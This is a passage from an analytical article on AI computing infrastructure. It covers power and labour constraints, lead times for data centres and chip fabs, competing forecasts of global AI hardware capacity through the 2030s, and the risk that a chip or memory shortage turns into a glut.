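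Workers may be harder to find than generators. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees that labour is a huge constraint, but expects higher wages to attract more workers and factories in Asia to ship large sections of data centres ready to connect.

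The *International AI Safety Report* gives an energy shortage as one reason for a possible slowdown before 2030. For the next two or three years, though, power seems more likely to delay particular sites than to stop the industry from growing. Delays are already common. In March 2026 Patel said Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller cloud companies had all had them.

The risk grows with chip output. If chipmakers ever reached Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year, data centres would need about 250 gigawatts of new power annually, four times what the three large turbine makers can produce for all their customers. Engines, fuel cells and solar power would have to provide most of the new power.

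### Why buildings and power supplies outlast the chips

Owners often plan to use an AI chip for about five years. It may still work after that, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Buildings, substations and power lines can last for decades and don't depend on any one generation of chips. SpaceXAI put Colossus 1 in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. Patel thinks it chose the site partly for access to grid power, gas and water.

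A surplus of buildings is less wasteful than a surplus of chips. Suppose developers finish more data centres in 2028 than there are chips to fill, and install the missing chips in 2031. If chips become 30% to 40% more efficient each year, the same power supply will support 2.2 to 2.7 times as much computing as it would have with 2028 chips. The owner loses three years of income and still pays interest on any loans, but the building and its power supply remain useful. A chip that sits in a warehouse for three years loses much of its value.

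Some spare grid capacity is normal. The IEA notes that data-centre owners often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and then add servers over time. After a period of overbuilding, a developer could install new chips without waiting years for a power line.

The inside of the building may need more work. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Patel says that racks now draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and that a coming Nvidia design will draw nearly a megawatt. One gigawatt of hardware would then fit in about 1,000 racks instead of nearly 8,000. An older hall would have plenty of floor space but might need new cooling pipes, different power equipment and, because a full rack can weigh more than a pickup truck, stronger floors.

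## How long a large expansion takes from decision to output

An expansion takes longer the further up the supply chain it has to reach. A small buyer can usually rent chips that are already running. A very large buyer may need more chips than existing factories can make, so someone has to build a factory first.

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates the lead time at different levels of investment by a single AI developer.

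| What has to happen | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

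The very large data centre could take as little as one year without the power plant. For the fab upgrade, Epoch AI allowed 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver its machines, plus time to install them and get them working well. For the new fab, it started from construction times of about two and a half years for American fabs built between 2010 and 2020, then added time for permits and preparation.

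These figures assume spare capacity at each level, which isn't always available. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues asked every smaller cloud company they knew for a small cluster of GPUs, but all were fully booked. The $300 billion threshold for new fabs can also be misleading, because chipmakers respond to all customers' combined orders. Four technology companies planned to spend about $600 billion in 2026, so the industry already needed new fabs.

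### What the estimates count

Patel gives shorter times. He says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and as little as eight months for Amazon, while a fab takes two to three years. His figures cover construction, whereas Second and Ho measure from when investors can credibly commit to a project to somewhere between the first chips and full output.

A new fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up, based on figures from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive. He said that building takes two to three years and ramping up takes another one to two, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site. During the ramp-up, the chipmaker installs more machines, raises output and increases the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

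Expansion takes longer when it includes developing a new manufacturing process. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14 (the successor to 2 nanometres), build capacity for it and ramp it up. AI companies don't have to wait that long for more chips, because TSMC can build more fabs for processes it already has.

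Recent projects fit the shorter range. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later. In Kumamoto, Japan, it had started building its second fab by January 2026 and plans to begin production in 2028, Focus Taiwan reported. The fastest example is an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which TSMC announced in October 2026 and expects to be producing by the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. That is less than two years, but TSMC may have started planning the fab well before it announced it.

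Data-centre construction times also leave out preparation. When Wei asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity, they told him they had started planning for it five or six years earlier. Amazon's eight months of construction may therefore have followed years of planning for electricity.

Estimates for particular sites can also change quickly. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. It now expects Hyperion to be finished in 2028.

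### A model in which growth slows itself down

As a rule of thumb, Second and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time. The table above shows a similar pattern. Going from a $3 billion data centre to $300 billion and a new fab is a hundredfold increase in spending and adds about three years, or 1.5 years per tenfold increase. At smaller scales, each tenfold increase adds less time.

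Their example is OpenAI, which they estimated had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would take just over five years to reach $1 trillion:

ln (1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

This would be late 2030. With longer lead times, Second and Ho moved the date to about 2035. Each round of investment takes longer than the one before, so the delays add up to several years even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase.

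A simple reconstruction comes close to their date. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase is one round of investment. The first round takes a year, and later rounds get longer as the developer grows:

length of a round in years = 1 + log₁₀ (compute at the start of the round ÷ $15 billion)

| OpenAI's compute | Constant growth | With longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
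| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

By the end, growth has slowed from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.3-fold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase. If they grew by eight months instead, the same calculation would give mid-2033, and four months would give early 2032. Second and Ho considered four months plausible, but gave their own estimate as a year in one place and eight months in another.

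### Spending has grown faster than the model

Analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, that would be worth $190 billion to $300 billion, while the model's figure for the same date is about $45 billion.

Part of the gap comes from how Second and Ho valued OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI already had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, which would be worth $23 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, so Second and Ho's figure of just over $15 billion for 2025 must leave out some of the cost. Growth rates give a fairer comparison. OpenAI's power capacity, which roughly tracks the money invested, tripled in 2025 and was on course to grow between 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold in 2026. Growth in both years is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Second and Ho expected even without longer lead times.

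Patel expects OpenAI's capacity to double from about 6 gigawatts to 12 in 2027. If it doubled again in 2028, OpenAI would have 24 gigawatts, worth roughly $1 trillion, six years earlier than the model predicts. These figures are plans and extrapolations, and OpenAI could easily fall short of them.

OpenAI could grow this fast because it rented data centres that cloud companies had already started building, and its chips came partly from wafers that phone makers would otherwise have used. Long lead times will limit its growth more once it can no longer take a larger share of existing capacity. Growth is expected to slow from threefold in 2026 to twofold in 2027, which is at least the direction the model predicts.

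Investors also learned about returns sooner than Second and Ho's model assumes. The labs' revenue from existing hardware rose so quickly that investors had good reason to pay for more before the last round of building was finished. In the model, investors wait for each new system to open and earn money before paying for a larger one.

### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

Patel says companies plan for less demand at each step up the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and its suppliers plan for less again. In some cases, he says, they plan for half.

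Small reductions add up. Suppose developers want 100 units of hardware, and four companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer asks for:

100 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 units

If one of the four companies plans for half instead, the result is about 36. The last company in the chain, such as a maker of mirrors for lithography machines, might then build about a third of what developers wanted while thinking it was expanding generously.

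Patel mostly blames suppliers for not believing in AI enough. Wei gave a better reason for caution in July 2026. He believed each customer's forecast was honest, but thought the forecasts added up to too much because chief executives are supposed to be aggressive. For example, if three AI developers each expect to win half the market, their combined orders will be 50% too high even if the market grows exactly as they expect.

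On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. He had spent months asking cloud companies about their returns and checking that they could afford their orders. TSMC also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips won't sit in storage. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported that TSMC had sent teams to the United States to look at power supplies and building sites.

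Past busts have made manufacturers more careful. Memory makers stopped building after they lost money in 2023, and TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 8% a year, capacity takes nine years to double. TSMC also prefers customers with steady demand. Patel says it was more eager to supply wafers for Amazon's general-purpose processors than for Amazon's AI chips, because it expected the processor business to be more stable.

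Investors also have reason to fund expansion in stages. Increasing compute a thousandfold at once would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Second and Ho therefore expected investors to fund a tenfold increase and look at the results before deciding on the next one. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

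Chipmakers keep similar options open. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but in July 2026 Wei would not give a schedule for the latest $100 billion, saying the schedule depended on the market. In October the company raised its sales growth forecast for the year to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). This is only weak evidence of caution, since TSMC had raised the budget from $52–56 billion three months earlier and the year was nearly over.

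Expanding in stages takes much longer if each stage has to finish before the next begins. Three stages with lead times of two, three and four years would then take nine years in total. TSMC has instead overlapped its investments. It spent $41 billion in 2025 and increased its budget by about half in 2026, well before most of the capacity from the 2025 investment could produce anything.

### Does a large expansion take five to ten years?

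A large expansion can take that long, but reaching the upper end involves a lot of waiting. Expansion takes longest when it is so large that even the makers of chipmaking machines have to grow first. The table below combines the estimates above with an assumption that a toolmaker such as ASML and its suppliers need two to three years to expand. That assumption fits ASML's statement in October 2026 that it was looking for more capacity mainly in 2028 and beyond.

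| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Toolmaker and its suppliers expand | 2–3 years |
| Toolmaker builds and delivers the machines | 1–1.5 years |
| Chipmaker builds the fab | 2–3 years |
| Chipmaker ramps up output and yield | 1–2 years |
| Chips go through production, packaging and installation | about 6 months |
| **Total if each step waits for the one before** | **6.5–10 years** |

A chipmaker can build the fab while the toolmaker expands, which reduces the total to between 4.5 and 7 years. If the toolmaker already has enough capacity, the fab building becomes the slowest part, and the total is 3.5 to 5.5 years. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years.

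Ten years is therefore realistic only if each company waits for the previous one to finish, or if permits and new technology cause long delays. Very large sites can also take a decade to fill, as SK Hynix's plans for Yongin show, but they start producing long before then.

The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, more than two years before TSMC raised its capital spending to a new high. Wei said that the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that the large increase would come in 2028 and 2029. Supply would therefore increase substantially five to seven years after demand jumped.

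Five to ten years is a reasonable range for how long the whole industry takes to respond to a surprise, though five to seven is more likely than ten. A single fab takes less time than that once a company has decided to build it. In October 2026, TSMC's Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while the company was expanding (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

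### How companies could shorten the wait

The best-known example of a fast build is Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes about two years. The site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates it had 200,000 by February 2025.

Colossus 1 shows that a determined company can greatly speed up the last step, but it started with an existing factory building and bought chips that Nvidia was already making. Its first 100,000 H100-equivalents were about 1.5% of the roughly 6.7 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. One customer of that size can get its chips ahead of other buyers, but there would not be enough chips if everyone tried to build this fast.

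Prepayment could help earlier in the supply chain, because it moves the risk from the supplier to the customer. Nvidia got a large share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers partly by placing non-cancellable orders earlier than its rivals. When Google asked for more in 2025, TSMC said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Early commitments mainly determine who gets the chips in the short run, but over several years they also give suppliers a reason to build more capacity.

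Patel suggested going further and paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines two years later. He doubted that ASML would agree, and thought it would struggle to make extra machines in time anyway. A deposit can remove a supplier's hesitation, which delayed TSMC by more than two years, but a fab would still take time to build and ramp up.

Governments can shorten the preparation. TSMC says help from American authorities has let it speed up its work in Arizona, though it still has to meet permit requirements. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, so faster approvals could save more time than faster construction. Second and Ho also suggest applying for permits before securing funding, and mention a government crash programme as a more extreme option.

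Chipmakers can also raise output without building new factories. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and its main way to raise output in 2026 and 2027 is to get more wafers from existing lines. It is also in talks to use some of the capacity at Musk's Terafab project, on condition that TSMC runs the factory. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but would need much longer to develop a manufacturing process. TSMC could skip construction by moving its own process into a finished building, but it would still need the machines and time to ramp up production.

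Automation could eventually shorten every step. Robots might build data centres and fabs, and AI systems might design them, although Second and Ho call these ideas very speculative. Chipmakers have reported only small gains so far. Wei spoke of productivity improvements of 1% or 2% from using AI in TSMC's own fabs.

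## Forecasts of total computing capacity into the 2030s

Most forecasts of AI computing capacity stop at 2030 or 2031, soon after the fabs that companies are building now should reach volume production. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI hardware at the end of 2025. Forecasts for the end of 2030 range from about 120 gigawatts to more than 400. The biggest differences are between forecasts based on chip production and those based on electricity.

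### Two older forecasts

In August 2024 Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be in 2030 if developers kept increasing training compute about fourfold a year. It considered limits on electricity, chips and data, and a "latency wall", which arises because training involves many steps that must happen in order, and past a certain point extra chips don't make each step faster.

Epoch AI expected chip production to be sufficient. After allowing for the chips that other developers and customers would use, it estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) could go into one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

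Electricity was a tighter limit. Of the 30 gigawatts it projected for AI in American data centres, Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would control a third and put 80% of that into one run:

30 × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 gigawatts

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would need about 6 gigawatts, so Epoch AI judged it feasible.

The 100 million H100-equivalents are for a single training run. Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the world's supply, which implies a world stock of 250 million to 1 billion. That range still looks reasonable for 2030, although the power estimate proved much too low.

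The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, published its own forecast in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. Working backwards gives the stock two years earlier:

100 million ÷ 2.25² ≈ 20 million

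This matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so the forecast did well in its first year. It projected that the stock would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030.

### The newer forecasts from chip supply

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects slower growth. It puts the world's AI hardware at about 373 gigawatts in 2031. Yearly growth has already dropped from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and the paper projects a further fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the shortage of EUV machines.

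This forecast follows an update by the AI Futures Project. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 put that update at 300 gigawatts by 2030 and extended it by a year with a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. The final version omits the 300-gigawatt figure, so the AI Futures Project may have changed it since. However, 1.25-fold growth to 373 gigawatts implies about 298 gigawatts the year before, which is consistent with the draft.

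Two other publications from the group add little detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute to slow. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, but called it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Europe 2031 compares its total with the number of EUV machines, using Patel's estimates. Suppose the number in use rises evenly from 275 in 2026 to 700 in 2031, and 3.5 machines can make the chips for one gigawatt each year. Over the six years, they could make:

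(275 + 700) ÷ 2 × 6 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 840 gigawatts

This output is within Europe 2031's range of 780 to 870 gigawatts. AI would need about 41% of it to grow from 30 gigawatts to 373, or somewhat more if owners retired old chips.

But the limited supply of EUV machines doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Growth of 1.25-fold in 2031 means adding 75 gigawatts, well under half of Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling for 2030. For growth to slow that much, other industries would have to keep most of the machines, or something else, such as memory or money, would have to limit growth.

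Money could well be the limit. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 75 gigawatts in a single year would cost $2.9 trillion to $3.8 trillion. SK Hynix forecasts $3.4 trillion of investment in AI data centres in 2030, which is in the middle of that range, although as a memory maker it has reason to be optimistic.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends past trends to forecast that installed computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and AI's total power will grow between 1.5-fold and twofold a year. At those rates, total power would rise from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to between 230 and 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI thinks the most likely causes of a slowdown are nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

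These forecasts are not independent. Europe 2031 builds on the AI Futures Project's work, takes its EUV figures from Patel and uses Epoch AI's chip sales to measure the slowdown so far. An error in one of these sources could affect several forecasts.

### Forecasts from electricity and building plans

Energy analysts expect much less. The IEA's November outlook includes a little over 90 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity for AI, which would bring AI's total to about 120 gigawatts in 2030. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the agency's forecast involves $4 trillion of spending. At the costs per gigawatt above, this would pay for 80 to 105 gigawatts, so the agency's spending and capacity figures are at least consistent with each other.

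According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, the research firm Gartner expects all data centres to use more than 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about a quarter more than the IEA's forecast of 950. Gartner's figures for 2025 are 447 terawatt-hours of use and 104 gigawatts of capacity, so data centres used about half their capacity on average. At the same ratio, 1,200 terawatt-hours would mean about 280 gigawatts of capacity, or 140 gigawatts for AI if it accounted for half.

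Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up individual companies' plans. It forecasts that AI-focused data centres will grow 66-fold, from 2.3 gigawatts to 150 gigawatts by 2030. The starting figure is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's, so the forecast must define AI-focused data centres much more narrowly. Its growth rate is therefore not comparable with the others, and the 150 gigawatts may leave out a lot of AI hardware.

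*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead models AI's growth on earlier booms, such as the spread of personal computers and the dot-com boom. The most aggressive of its three scenarios adds 84 gigawatts to the American grid by 2030 and costs $2.35 trillion. With investment of about $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the cumulative total would pass $2.35 trillion in 2028 even if annual investment stayed at its 2027 level.

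The table converts the world forecasts to gigawatts of AI hardware at the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Published | Starting point | AI hardware, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | Chip supply | 435 GW |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Past trends | 230–960 GW |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Chip supply, with slowing growth | about 300 GW |
| Structure Research | July 2026 | Company plans | 150 GW |
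| Gartner | 2026 | Electricity use | about 140 GW, if half is for AI |
| IEA | November 2026 | Electricity and planned projects | about 120 GW |

The last three look too low. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the chips sold in 2026 will draw about 27 gigawatts. Suppose chipmakers then sold the same amount every year until 2030, with no growth at all:

30 + 5 × 27 = 165 gigawatts

The lower forecasts would be right only if sales fell or many chips sat unused. Either could happen, but neither is a good central forecast while TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are all expanding.

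Measuring capacity in gigawatts also understates the growth in computing power. If chips do 30% more computing per watt each year, Europe 2031's 300 gigawatts would power the equivalent of roughly 650 million H100s. That is about 30 times the stock at the end of 2025, with only ten times the power. The current trend would lead to a much larger stock, of about 2.1 billion, if sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, as Epoch AI found they had since 2024.

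The unit affects national shares too. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15% of world capacity in gigawatts in 2031, Europe 5% and the United States a little under 70%.

### Why capacity keeps rising when growth slows

The industry would sell about twice as much hardware a year, measured by power, even after growth in total capacity slowed from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year. Growing 2.2-fold from 30 gigawatts adds 36 gigawatts in a year, while growing 1.25-fold from 298 gigawatts adds 75.

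The stock changes according to a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions

The table assumes that capacity reaches 373 gigawatts at the end of 2031, and that owners then add 75 gigawatts a year and retire nothing. Spending would be roughly flat, because the power used per dollar of chips has stayed about constant. The table also assumes that each year's new chips do 1.3 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's and, for simplicity, that the whole 2031 stock is as efficient as the chips sold that year.

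| End of year | Power | Growth in power | Computing power (2031 = 1) | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 373 GW | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2032 | 448 GW | 20% | 1.26 | 26% |
| 2033 | 523 GW | 17% | 1.60 | 27% |
| 2034 | 598 GW | 14% | 2.04 | 28% |
| 2035 | 673 GW | 13% | 2.62 | 28% |
| 2036 | 748 GW | 11% | 3.36 | 29% |

If the amount of electrical power added each year stays constant, total power doubles in five years and computing capacity rises about 3.4-fold. The percentage growth in power falls each year, but annual growth in computing capacity rises towards 30%, the rate at which the chips improve.

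Retirements make a large difference. If owners retire hardware after six years, only the chips from 2031 to 2036 are left at the end of 2036. Power is then 6 × 75 = 450 gigawatts, and computing power is about 2.6 times its 2031 level. After that, each year's new chips only replace retired ones, so power stays at 450 gigawatts. Computing power still grows by 30% a year because the new chips do more computing per watt than the ones they replace.

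Both results are probably too low, because many chips in use in 2031 would be older and less efficient. If additions rose fairly evenly from 39 gigawatts in 2026 to 75 in 2031, the 2031 stock would do only about 60% as much computing as the table assumes. Computing power would then rise about fivefold by 2036, or 4.3-fold if chips were retired after six years.

Orders could also fall. If additions halved after 2031, computing power would still rise 2.2-fold by 2036 on the table's assumptions, but only 1.4-fold after accounting for retirements.

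The result depends even more on chips getting better. Without improvement, computing capacity would only double by 2036, in line with electrical power, and with six-year chip lifetimes it would rise by only 20%. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that found room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware. At 30% a year, that would take about 15 years, so physical limits probably won't stop progress before 2036, though chip designers could face practical problems sooner.

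### What flat spending means for training runs

The largest training runs could slow down much more sharply than total capacity. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argues that once spending levels off, training compute can grow only as fast as computation per dollar. The growth of the largest run is the product of four things:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in the share of hardware used × growth in the length of the run

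Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI found that most of the recent growth came from running more chips at once, and less from better chips and longer runs. Buying more chips takes more money, so this source of growth mostly disappears when spending is flat.

Longer training runs cannot replace growth in computing capacity for long. If a run takes more than about a year, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model.

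Developers could also use a larger share of the world's hardware for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that one leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, so using 25% would allow a run with ten times as much computing power. But this increase could happen only once, and one developer would need to control at least a quarter of the world's hardware and take much of it away from customers and experiments. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, which would be about 1% to 5% of a 300-gigawatt stock.

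The table shows how long a tenfold increase in training compute takes at different rates.

| Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years |

Nesov assumed that computation per dollar would improve 2.2-fold every two years, or about 1.5-fold a year. That is faster than the long-run average of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, but lower profit margins could make up the difference for a while. If Nvidia and other suppliers cut their margins enough to halve hardware prices over five years, that would add about 15% a year and turn 1.3-fold growth into 1.5-fold. At any of these rates, a tenfold increase would take at least three times as long as it does now.

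The argument's weakness is that it doesn't establish when spending will level off. It would apply equally if spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year in 2027 or at $4 trillion in 2032, but in the second case developers would have several more years of fast growth first. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI expected growth to slow even without a limit on spending, because larger projects take longer to build.

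### Beyond 2031

Fan, Wilson and colleagues note that most studies of data-centre energy demand look no more than five years ahead, because technology trends are so uncertain and researchers have no widely accepted method. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) looks further ahead, projecting AI chip capacity towards 2050 to estimate how many AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Shiller thinks current trends can be extended to 2030 "without too much doubt", but that predictions become less and less certain after that.

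In *Chart of the month* (2026), the Norwegian risk-assessment company DNV forecasts that growth in AI's power demand will shift from exponential to steep but roughly linear, as in the example with flat additions. It projects that data centres will use four times as much electricity by 2040, with AI accounting for three-fifths of the total. Starting from the IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, AI would use about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2040.

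Europe 2031 implies more than that nine years earlier. If AI data centres used half of their 373 gigawatts of capacity on average, they would consume about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year. Growth becomes less explosive in both forecasts, but the size the industry reaches by then differs by the equivalent of a decade or more of growth.

### What to watch by 2028

By the end of 2028, the forecasts will be far enough apart to test. The table assumes that the IEA's additions are the same every year and that those in Europe 2031 rise fairly evenly to 75 gigawatts in 2031. The last row assumes that sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips become 30% more efficient.

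| Forecast | Additions in 2028 | AI hardware, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 18 GW | about 85 GW |
| Europe 2031 | about 53 GW | about 170 GW |
| Recent growth in sales continues | about 100 GW | about 210 GW |

Additions to computing capacity are a better test of the forecasts than total capacity, because the forecasts differ more on additions. A full year of chip sales would be more reliable than one or two quarters, which can be weak just because buyers are waiting for a new generation of chips.

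Some evidence will come as early as December 2027, the date for which Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents. At the IEA's pace the stock would be only about 70 million by then, while the other two paths in the table would take it above 130 million. If OpenAI's capacity at that point is nearer 6 gigawatts than the "low double-digit" number the company forecast, one of the largest buyers will have slowed down or failed to get the hardware it wanted.

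The IEA's list of 93 large "AI factories", which Morales puts at around 50 gigawatts in total, is a useful sample of data centres. If most of them open on time, power and construction are holding the industry back less than the agency expects. If chip sales keep rising but data centres open late, unused chips will pile up.

Chip rental prices would help explain a slowdown in the growth of computing capacity. If additions to capacity stall while old chips still rent for more than they cost to run and replace, factories or power supplies are the limit, and growth could resume as more are built. If additions stall and rental prices fall, buyers no longer want all the hardware the industry can make.

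## How a shortage could turn into a glut

Memory makers have moved from shortage to glut many times. When chips are scarce, prices rise and every manufacturer can afford to build. They order new plants at about the same time, without knowing how much their competitors will produce in three years. Customers make the shortage look worse by hoarding chips and ordering the same ones from several suppliers. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding from Shenzhen to California, and the market research firm Counterpoint sees a risk of double ordering for servers.

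Plants that manufacturers start building during a shortage open years later, often close together, and by then customers may have full warehouses and start cancelling orders. A manufacturer that has paid for a plant keeps running it as long as prices cover materials, power and wages, so output stays high while prices fall. Manufacturers then stop investing, which leads to the next shortage.

The last memory bust came after people bought extra PCs and phones during the pandemic and then stopped. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, there were 31 weeks of memory in stock by early 2023. Micron's annual revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, and its gross margin dropped from about 40% to about minus 30% in two quarters. SemiWiki reported that memory makers cut investment below the level needed to maintain existing capacity.

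Jim Handy, who runs the chip research firm Objective Analysis, expects something similar to happen again. He thinks gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters, and that prices will eventually return to 2024 levels (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). That speed is plausible, because Micron's margin fell by about 70 percentage points in the same length of time.

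### The fibre-optic overbuild

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. Researchers at AT&T measured the traffic and found that it was only roughly doubling each year.

Traffic kept growing throughout the bust, but far too slowly to fill the cables. The usual estimates are that only a few per cent of the fibre was in use by 2002. The cable company Global Crossing listed $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy that January. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and could sell capacity cheaply because it had paid so little.

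Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can make an old cable carry more by replacing the equipment at each end. The closest equivalent in AI is the data-centre building and its power supply. Chips lose their value much faster than fibre. If computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, a chip that sits idle for five years has to compete with new ones that do 3.7 times as much work per dollar. Owners of surplus chips would therefore have to find users for them within a few years.

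### Warnings for 2028 and 2029

Most predictions of a glut concern memory. Investors were already worried about oversupply in July 2026, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) gave 2028 as the possible date. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) also expected the turning point in 2028, because several new production sites begin to raise output that year. Some of the new capacity will arrive in 2029 (Castellano, 2026, *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the shortage to ease in 2027 and the market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Howell, writing for CSIS in September, also warned of overcapacity.

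Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow 50% from 2026 to 2028, or about 22% a year, and has moved its timetable forward by more than six months. Omdia's demand forecast implied that manufacturers needed to raise wafer output by only about 15% a year, so growth at Counterpoint's rate would produce a surplus if Omdia is right. If investment in AI data centres grows by nearly 50% a year, as SK Hynix expects, manufacturers could easily sell the extra memory.

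Memory could be in glut without AI hardware as a whole being in glut. Memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending, so halving its price would let the same money buy about 18% more hardware, provided TSMC could make the processors. That increase would be useful but much smaller than what the industry adds in a normal year.

### Is demand for tokens really growing tenfold?

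In May 2026 Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a fixed-size model was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, chips would become scarcer every year and a glut would be impossible.

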